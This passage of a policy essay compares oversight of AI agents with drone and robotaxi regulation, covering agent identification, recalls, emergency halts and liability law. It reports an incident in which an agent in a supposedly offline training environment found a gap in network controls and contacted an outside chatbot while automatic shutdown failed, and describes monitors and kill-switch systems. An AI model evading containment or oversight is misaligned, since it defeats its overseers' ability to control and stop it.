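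Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, as MLex (2026) reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In the latest stage of the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn failed to use the same hacking law to stop the company hiQ from collecting its public data. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in 2022 LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

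Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed the new complaint. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

Amazon has good reason to want to know what software is using its customers' accounts. But while a drone that broadcasts its identity is allowed to fly, a shopping agent that identifies itself to Amazon may be shut out, which gives its makers a reason to hide it. Besides security, Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer.

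A law could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, limit the reasons for which the largest platforms may refuse them. These platforms could refuse an agent for security reasons but not to protect their own recommendations. Small merchants could still refuse any agent, since their refusals limit what customers can buy much less.

The ruling could also lead Amazon to pursue users, if they are the ones accessing its site. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A shopper could break Amazon's terms without knowing that the assistant had failed to identify itself.

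### What the invoice agent's identifier would name

Suppose the workshop's invoice agent emails a timber merchant to dispute a bill. The merchant wants to know whether the email is genuine and who will take responsibility for it. An identifier could refer to any of five things.

| Named in the identifier | What the merchant learns | What the merchant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which AI company's model wrote the email | Who owes the money, since thousands of unrelated agents may use that model |
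| Agent product | Which accounting-software firm to tell about a fault | Which of the firm's customers sent the email |
| Deployer | That the workshop sent it | Which run of the agent went wrong |
| User | Which bookkeeper set the task | Which run of the agent went wrong |
| Session | The number of that one run | Who is responsible, unless someone can look up the number |

It would be best to give the merchant the deployer's identity and the session number, because the workshop is the merchant's customer and the session number would lead an investigator to the right log. The accounting-software firm could keep the rest on file, including the model version, the agent's instructions and the bookkeeper's name. Remote ID similarly keeps the owner's name out of the broadcast. But as the police found, such a record is useful only if someone can get access to it. The firm should therefore have a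 deadline for answering a valid request, perhaps two working days.

The choice also determines how many agents must stop when a regulator withdraws a registration. Withdrawing the model's registration would stop every agent built on it, including those that had done nothing wrong, while withdrawing the workshop's would stop only one.

The workshop itself would gain more from identifying its suppliers, because its main risk is a forged invoice. Suppose large suppliers start sending invoices with a verified identifier, and the agent pays those within a day but holds all others for the bookkeeper. A two-person sawmill that emails an ordinary PDF would wait longer for its money through no fault of its own. It would be in the same position as the old aircraft without a transmitter. The workshop could offer another way to verify the sender, such as a call to a number already on file, much as the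 FAA lets drones without Remote ID fly at a club's field.

### Copied agents and missing identifiers

Anyone can copy an agent, or type another agent's number into an email. Digital signatures would let recipients detect most such impersonation. The accounting-software firm would hold a secret key and use it to compute a code from each message, its recipient and the time. The merchant's software would check the code with the matching public key in the register. A copied agent without the secret key could not produce a valid code, and a code copied from one email would fail on any other. The signature shows only that the firm vouched for the message, so it would not catch an honest mistake. A thief who stole the key could also sign anything in the firm's name.

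An agent that carries no identifier at all is harder to deal with. An officer with a receiver can see a drone whose transmitter is switched off and tell that the signal is missing, but an agent working through a person's browser can look just like that person.

Supporters of registration can argue that businesses would refuse unidentified agents, as airspace rules exclude unidentified drones. A drone pilot who ignores the rules can still take off, but a bank can reject any payment instruction that lacks a valid credential. The merchant can also phone the workshop about an unsigned email. Amazon has a harder job because it has to guess which visitors are agents. If websites treated every undeclared visitor as a possible agent, people would have to keep proving that they were human. They would bear a burden created by someone else's machines, as the private pilots fear they will. A registration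 rule should therefore start with payments and signed contracts, where the other party can check an identifier without inspecting every human visitor.

Identifying an agent also exposes the people behind it. If the invoice agent used one permanent number everywhere, suppliers could combine their records to learn what the workshop buys and how much it pays. A new session number for each supplier would prevent them from linking the records by number, but they would also have to leave the workshop's name out of any data they shared. The accounting-software firm would still hold the whole history, which amounts to tracking the workshop. Deleting the history after 30 days would protect the workshop's privacy but could destroy the evidence of a double payment that nobody noticed until the year-end accounts. It would be better to keep the log for longer and release only the entries that concern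 a particular complaint.

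## Recalls, fleet restrictions and orders to stop

Knowing which company runs a faulty system helps only if someone can make that company repair or stop it. Authorities have five main powers over driverless cars already in service. NHTSA can require recalls nationwide, and California's rules provide the other four.

| Power | Who uses it | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect recall | The company, voluntarily or on NHTSA's order | Requires a repair to every affected vehicle | The company completes the repair |
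| Restriction | California DMV | Limits fleet size, area, speed, weather or hours, or puts a person back in the car | The company gives the DMV data on how it dealt with the problem |
| Suspension | California DMV | Takes the affected cars off the road | The DMV accepts that the company has dealt with the problem |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer | Records an alleged traffic violation | The company may contest it |
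| Emergency geofence | Local emergency officials | Tells the fleet to leave or avoid an area | The period set by the official runs out |

A recall requires a company to repair its cars but does not by itself take them off the road. A regulator can do that with a suspension, though a suspension does not fix the fault. Restrictions, which the California DMV announced among its new enforcement tools in April 2026, are milder than a suspension. If a company's cars misjudge wet roads, for example, the department can bar them from driving in the rain and leave the rest of the service alone.

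Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department normally gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends a permit. It can suspend a permit immediately if there is an imminent hazard or if a company misrepresents safety information, as it did with Cruise in 2023. It can also do so if the driving software is under an open NHTSA recall, but that suspension covers only the recalled cars.

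### How one update reaches every car

When a carmaker recalls a faulty airbag, each owner gets a letter and has to take the car to a garage, and some never do. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can send new software to all of them over a network. To get a similar result with driverless cars that people buy, California bars the maker from letting a car drive itself on public roads until it has the available safety updates.

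A faulty update can spread just as fast. In December 2024 OpenAI deployed a tool for collecting data about its own systems. Four minutes later the tool overwhelmed most of the company's large computing clusters, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. In July 2025 another faulty change disrupted one OpenAI model for about 20 minutes before engineers reversed it, according to the company's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*.

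Engineers noticed those faults quickly because requests failed. A car with a bad update may drive normally until it reaches a situation that the update made it handle worse, and by then the whole fleet may have the same fault. The company can update a few cars first, but the others then keep the old fault for longer. A temporary restriction, like Waymo's after the San Antonio flood, makes that delay safer.

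### The school bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus (the blog Bot Mutiny, 2026). Atlanta's schools reported six violations (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Austin's school district documented 19 during the 2025 school year (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

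*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the defect could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025. It told NHTSA that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November, 23 days before the filing (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

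The violations continued. In 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped behind a school bus, received help from a remote worker in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. If the worker told the car it could go, the new software might have worked as intended and still left the children unprotected. A full repair would then have to cover the question the car sends to the remote worker, what the worker can see, and whether the worker can overrule a stop arm. Waymo could make its cars wait until the arm folds in, whatever the worker says, but they would occasionally wait a long time behind a broken-down bus.

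On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, about three quarters of those Waymo owns. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it will look for their causes. It closed its earlier investigation in favour of this one and has not yet reached a finding.

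The later incidents are strong evidence that the update did not end the problem, but they don't show that it had no effect. Bot Mutiny points out that the total count is hidden, and "a majority" is a share of that total, not a rate. Suppose NHTSA knew of 10 incidents from three months of school before the update and 15 from nine months of school after it. Then 60% would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had halved.

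Waymo responds that it has received no citation over a school bus since March. This is also weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it.

Neither figure accounts for how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, which the company could probably count from its cars' recordings. If the old software illegally passed one bus in 500, then by the rule of three the new software would need 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that it was better. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 15,000 such encounters.

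NHTSA could check a patch without waiting for that many real buses. It could ask Waymo to replay each recorded incident in simulation with the new software. It could then test the cars around a bus parked on a closed track, varying the traffic, the light and the advice from remote staff. Until the cars passed, a restriction could keep them off school bus routes when children travel. Texas had no permits for driverless cars until May 2026, so it could not have attached such a restriction to one in 2025.

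The school district's records were valuable because Waymo did not control them. A company's report that it has installed a patch on every car is useful, but someone outside the company also needs to monitor how the cars behave around school buses.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In late May, local media reported that a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

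Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a design is inadequate even though no part has failed. The term may matter because a company could otherwise argue that a car working as designed has no defect to recall. But the letter named no companies, and NHTSA asked for solutions by the end of July without specifying penalties, as Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

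California has set deadlines. Since 1 July 2026, its deployment rules have required companies to certify the following for driverless cars under 10,001 pounds:

- Remote staff who know the car's situation answer the emergency line within 30 seconds.
- An official near a car can reach those staff through its voice link within 30 seconds.
- The staff can immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
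- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message.

The last rule gives the company two minutes to send the instruction, but it sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV reworded its draft after companies objected that it went beyond the underlying state law. Some cars may be unable to leave quickly, for instance if a fire engine has boxed them in, but the rule could at least have required the company to tell officials which cars were still in the area.

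Officials also need to prepare in advance. When they first ask to use geofencing messages, a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to give them the information they need to start.

Police in California can now also cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The officer issues a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which lists the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's number plate. The notice carries no fine. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

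One person interviewed for ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* said that whether the notice is a fine or "just some bookkeeping" matters less than what happens next. That seems right, because a large company would hardly notice a fine of a few hundred dollars, but 30 notices for the same dangerous turn could lead the DMV to restrict its fleet. However, under the statute, the company itself must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The police should send the DMV a copy directly, so that the DMV does not depend on the company that broke the rule to report it.

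### Who could recall an agent

No US agency can order the recall of a software agent the way NHTSA can for a car. The government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it had to use export controls. According to Forkast, a bill called the Kill Switch Act was before Congress in August 2026.

Suppose an update makes the invoice agent misread credit notes. The joinery workshop returns $600 of faulty hinges, and the supplier sends a credit note, which the workshop should deduct from its next bill. The agent treats the note as an invoice and pays the supplier another $600. Several parties could stop the agent, each with different side effects.

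| Who acts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company withdraws the model version | Every agent using that version, including those with no fault | Agents using other models |
| The accounting-software firm restores the previous version of the agent | The fault, for all of the firm's customers | Similar faults in other firms' agents |
| The bank blocks the agent's login | Payments from the workshop's account | The agent's emails to suppliers |
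| The bookkeeper switches the agent off | The workshop's own agent | The same fault at the firm's other customers |

A recall order should usually go to the accounting-software firm, which can correct the agent for all its customers without shutting down unrelated products. If the fault comes from the AI company's model, other firms' agents may share it, and the AI company should have to warn those firms.

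The order would need to define a defect. It might define one as a failure that testers can reproduce, on a kind of document the agent is meant to handle, at a rate above a published limit. Counting any wrong payment as a defect would be too broad, because every agent will make some mistakes. Testers would need repeated attempts, since an agent may read a credit note correctly nine times and get it wrong the tenth. They could run 1,000 credit notes through the old and new versions. If the old version misread two and the new one misread 80, the update would clearly have made the agent worse.

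To close the recall, the firm would have to prove that every customer had the corrected version and that the correction worked. An outside tester should test the agent on credit notes the firm had never seen. The tester should also run ordinary invoices, in case the correction had also made the agent reject genuine bills. After the release, the firm should count how many credit notes the agent handled, so that it could calculate an error rate from complaints.

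In 2026, OpenAI in effect recalled a model built for long-running tasks and checked the repair before restoring limited access. During limited use inside the company, the model had failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and added a monitor. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it, but the user may let the model continue if the alarm was false. However, OpenAI itself judged whether the repair was adequate, and tests built from known failures may miss new kinds of failure.

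### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI can also stop its research models centrally, using a system called Control Room that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), which summarized OpenAI's November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. The delay exists because the infrastructure briefly stores each permission to run before checking it again. If Control Room itself fails, the models also stop.

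The 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop the model. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

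Detection and review can take much longer than the halt. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff must pause the run if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A model could therefore run for an hour before the 35-second halt began. California's hotline rule has a similar shortcoming, because it measures how quickly someone answers the phone, but an ambulance has to wait until the car moves.

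Control Room covers research, so the 35-second figure does not show how quickly OpenAI could stop a customer's agent. OpenAI also decides for itself when to stop and restart. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. This documentation would give an outside reviewer something to check before a restart.

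### When stopping does harm

An order to stop assumes that stopping is safe, which is not always true. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Moving can be worse, as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. California lets emergency officials have a car held still or moved, so the choice is made by someone who can see the scene.

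An order to stop may reach the invoice agent partway through a batch of payments, for example when the bank has accepted 14 of 25. Stopping the agent outright could leave those 14 unrecorded, but letting it finish the batch could send the other 11 to a fraudster. The order should therefore block new payments immediately but let the agent, or a simpler program, record those already accepted.

Restarting a paused system also carries risks. In an outage report, OpenAI describes a protective pause during which automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the company's model-serving engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

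The accounting-software firm could make the same mistake with payments. If a thousand customers each pay about 10 invoices per working day, a two-day halt would leave 20,000 payments waiting. Some bookkeepers would have paid urgent bills by hand during the halt, so releasing the whole queue would pay those suppliers twice. The firm should first check each waiting payment against the customer's current bank records, then release the queue gradually.

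Control Room stops everything when it fails. That suits research, where a lost hour mostly costs money, but an agent defending a hospital's network should fall back to a few actions that the hospital's staff have approved in advance.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Central recalls work only when somebody controls the running system, as an AI company does when it hosts its own model. If the company has released the model openly, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete other people's copies, and it may not know who has them.

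This may matter less to the workshop if the accounting-software firm runs an openly released model on its own servers, because the firm can still replace the model for all its customers, much as a robotaxi company updates its own cars. But if the workshop runs the model on a computer in its office, somebody there has to install the correction, as with a traditional car recall.

Recalls are harder when the user wants the faulty behaviour, as a fraudster does when his copy of a model writes convincing fake invoices. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment, but nobody can make the fraudster install an update. A regulator therefore has to consider this kind of harm before a model's open release, because a later recall would reach only people willing to comply.

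## Liability when no human is driving

A recall can prevent further harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has already been injured or lost money. Compensation depends on liability, the legal responsibility to pay for a loss. After an ordinary crash, the driver is the obvious person to sue. If software was driving, the victim may have to choose between the car's owner, its manufacturer, the company that wrote the software and a person in the front seat who wasn't watching the road.

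### Compensation and punishment

Five legal terms come up repeatedly in this debate:

- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The injured person usually has to prove both the failure and the link to the harm.
- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes.
- **Strict liability** applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution, such as the operator of a chemical plant that leaks. Product liability is often strict, because the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness.
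- **Vicarious liability** makes one person pay for another's wrong. If an electrician's faulty wiring burns down a house, the electrician's employer may have to pay.
- **Compulsory insurance** is cover that the law requires people to buy before they do something risky, so that there is money to pay a victim.

Compensation is meant to restore what the victim lost, while fines, prison sentences and punitive damages are meant to punish. One party can pay compensation while another faces punishment. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

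### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain deals with compensation and punishment in separate laws. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation. It applies to cars on an official list while they are "driving themselves", meaning nobody is controlling or needs to monitor them.

Suppose such a car hits a cyclist. The claim would go through these steps:

1. The car's insurer pays for the cyclist's injuries and damaged bicycle. The cyclist doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.
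2. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the insurer pays proportionately less.
3. Once the amount is settled, the insurer can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the maker of a faulty sensor.
4. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums.

The legal scholar James Goudkamp describes the insurer's liability as strict. *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that this liability is meant to spare people a long and costly case against the manufacturer. The firm says the claimant must prove that the vehicle was "at fault", but the Act requires only that the vehicle caused or partly caused the accident.

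Owners keep some responsibility for their car's software. If an owner makes a software change that the policy prohibits, or fails to install an update that they should know is critical to safety, the policy can exclude the owner's injuries. The insurer must still pay an injured stranger, but it can recover the money from the owner. A person in charge of the car gets nothing for an accident that was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when it shouldn't have.

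One objection is that the scheme treats victims unequally. A pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove negligence, while one who suffers the same injuries from an automated car doesn't have to. The difference is defensible because a witness can see a driver run a red light, but few pedestrians could show what was wrong with a car's software.

### The company that answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with authorisation and offences. Each authorised vehicle must have a company behind it, called the authorised self-driving entity. This may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership between them, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the required standard or commits a traffic infraction, as Taylor Wessing's *The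 UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains.

Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and able to take control but is not controlling it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person is not guilty of any offence that results from how the car drives. The protection can continue after they take over. For example, if the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and then hands back control, they are not guilty of an offence that results from the car's mistake, as long as they then drive as carefully as a competent driver would.

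The immunity doesn't cover everything. A user-in-charge can still commit an offence by:

- failing to drive properly after the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out
- walking away from a car that has stopped somewhere illegal
- not paying a toll
- tampering with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions
- being drunk or unlicensed, however well the car drives

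Anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the handover period had not ended. In practice they will need the car's records. The Act also protects someone who uses the car after the government has suspended its authorisation, if they could not reasonably have known.

Much of this is not yet in use. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. A consultation on ten draft safety principles, which will help decide which vehicles qualify, closed in September 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026.

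London's first robotaxi service, which Wayve runs with Uber, operates under ordinary private hire licences rather than those permits, so its cars need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). If that driver has to monitor the car, the car isn't "driving itself" under the 2018 Act, and a victim would have to claim against the driver in the usual way. The insurer-pays-first rule has been in force since April 2021, but there is little experience of how well it works.

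### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no equivalent national scheme, so courts mostly apply state law to each crash. The best-known case involves a car whose driver was supposed to be watching the road.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

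Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver. He settled with the plaintiffs before the trial and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had exaggerated what the system could do, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

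On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) puts the full compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
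| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0 million |

Tesla does not have to pay McGee's $86 million share. The plaintiffs could recover that only from McGee, who had already settled. Few drivers could pay that much, and Florida, unlike Britain, does not require most of them to carry insurance against injuring other people.

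To award punitive damages, the jury needed "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Hanson Bridgett argues that $200 million was not excessive because Tesla was worth about $1 trillion. The award was about 0.02% of Tesla's value (Hanson Bridgett mistakenly says 0.0002%), but a share of market value is an odd measure of how badly a company behaved.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July.

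The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with three trade associations, is the most detailed attack on the verdict. Florida courts have two tests for a defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Under both tests, the court considers the technology available when the company made the product.

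The plaintiffs pointed out that the car lacked a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features weren't standard in 2019, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. It also warns that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

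The warning about false alarms is reasonable, but it applies only to the braking. General Motors had sold a system called Super Cruise since 2017 that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver. The other two features were therefore possible in 2019, though uncommon.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury assigned 67% of the blame for the crash to the driver, McGee. But punitive damages depend on how reckless Tesla's own conduct was, and a company could bear a third of the blame for a crash because it knowingly sold a dangerous product.

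Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, so that limit would be about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand.

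Electrek also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Victims who have to prove a defect depend on evidence that the manufacturer controls, and the plaintiffs here needed more than six years to get a verdict.

A bill to limit the liability of companies that make Level 2 systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026. The maker of such a system can therefore still be liable in Florida for a crash that happened while a human was driving, and it may not know how much it owes until a jury decides.

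### The case for moving liability to developers

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief from the think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, argue that software agents should follow the British approach. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Responsibility for harm should lie with whoever controls the activity that causes it.
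2. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user has less control over it.
3. Liability should therefore move from users towards developers as autonomy rises.

The brief sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside tools they can use. It gives two versions of who should be liable at each level.

| Level | Kind of agent | Liability in the brief's summary | Liability in its main text |
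|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks with close oversight | Mostly the user | The user |
| 3 | More advanced decisions | Starts to move to developers | The user |
| 4 | Open-ended goals, perhaps with approval steps | Starts to move to developers | Moves away from the user |
| 5 | Decides and acts with little human involvement | Mainly developers | Moves away from the user |

The difference at Level 3 would matter in court, since many agents that people use at work are in the middle of the scale. Soder and colleagues intend the levels as a guide to what counts as reasonable care, and suggest that strict liability might suit Level 5.

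The British Acts support a sliding scale less than the brief suggests. Their single threshold is whether an approved vehicle is driving itself. Officials decide in advance which vehicles qualify, so a court doesn't have to work out a car's level of automation after a crash. The 2018 Act makes an insurer pay first but leaves everyone else's liability unchanged, so a developer pays in the end only if it would have been liable anyway.

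The brief also describes the 2024 Act as making the authorised company criminally responsible for the driving, but the company isn't convicted of speeding when its car speeds. The Act relies mainly on civil sanctions and the power to withdraw the authorisation, though it makes giving false safety information a crime.

### Does liability follow control?

The first premise is plausible because liability encourages people to prevent harm, and only someone with control can prevent it. But the law often makes people pay for harm they don't control. An employer pays for an employee's mistake partly because the employer profits from the work, and a British insurer pays for a crash because it has the money. The premise would be better if it covered only who bears the loss in the end, not who pays first.

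The second premise fits cars better than agents. A robotaxi passenger can choose a destination but cannot adjust how the car brakes. The joinery workshop chooses which inbox its invoice agent reads, which suppliers it may pay and how much it may spend. Even if the agent then works unsupervised for a month, the workshop has controlled how much harm it can do.

Soder and colleagues accept part of this. They say that users must take care in choosing and overseeing an agent, because otherwise people might use very autonomous agents carelessly, believing that someone else would pay. They add that users of agents need to take more care than users of driverless cars in Britain, because no authority has approved the agent. British law similarly protects people from the consequences of how a car drives, but not from the consequences of tampering with it. The workshop would then answer for the permissions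 it sets, and developers would answer for what the agent does within them.

A liability rule based on control also gives developers a reason to add approval steps. Soder and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it would lead to agents that people can stop. But developers could also add approval buttons mainly to shift blame to the user. If the bookkeeper has to approve 200 payments a day and sees only a supplier's name and a total, the bookkeeper has very little control over them. A court could apply the British handover rule and hold the user responsible only after a clear request with enough time to respond. The request should also include enough information to spot the mistake.

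Another problem with the conclusion is that "developers" can mean several companies. The workshop may be unable to show whether the AI company or the accounting-software firm caused a mistake. Soder and colleagues would often hold them jointly responsible, so a victim could claim from either and the companies would divide the cost between them. That helps victims, but it could make the AI company pay for the mistakes of a badly designed agent it had never heard of. Britain avoids this dispute by having one company accept responsibility for how a driverless car drives before it goes on the road. For invoice agents, the accounting-software firm would be the natural choice, because it decides how the agent uses the model and can seek repayment from the AI company under their contract.

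### Financial loss and the new EU directive

Even a developer that is clearly at fault may owe nothing in tort, the area of law that covers wrongs such as negligence. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in tort for financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Otherwise a single mistake, such as cutting a power cable, could make someone liable to every business that lost a day's trade. This problem rarely arises with driverless cars because they usually cause harm by hitting something, but an AI agent that pays the wrong person often causes only financial loss.

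The British insurance rule has the same limit. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and property damage, so a law for AI agents modeled on it would not cover a wrong payment unless lawmakers also changed the definition of damage.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It settles a long argument by treating software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. It makes several other changes that would help someone harmed by an agent:

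- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update.
- The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, can be liable as well as the company that built it into a product.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

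If these rules had applied to the Key Largo crash, Tesla's failure to hand over data could have counted directly towards proof of a defect. But only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, and excludes property and data used only for work. A family might be able to claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but the workshop could not, because it is a company and its loss is financial.

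The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses in the EU must therefore rely mainly on national law and their contracts.

### What courts have decided so far

Rulings on simpler AI systems give some idea of how courts may treat agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

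Moffatt's loss was purely financial. He recovered it because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. This is one of the main exceptions to the limit on recovering purely financial loss. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, a timber merchant that loses money because the workshop's agent gave it false information could have a claim against the workshop.

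*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that developers may be liable for what their software does. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday directly, on the theory that it was the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

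The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool of its user. Its ruling was about access to computers under a hacking law, so it doesn't settle who would pay if the assistant bought the wrong thing.

### A forged invoice for $40,000

Suppose the workshop orders a $40,000 cutting machine and raises the agent's payment limit so it can pay the bill. The workshop also lets the agent update suppliers' bank details from emails. A fraudster sends a forged invoice in the dealer's name with a new account number. The agent pays it, the fraudster empties the new account, and the real dealer still wants its money.

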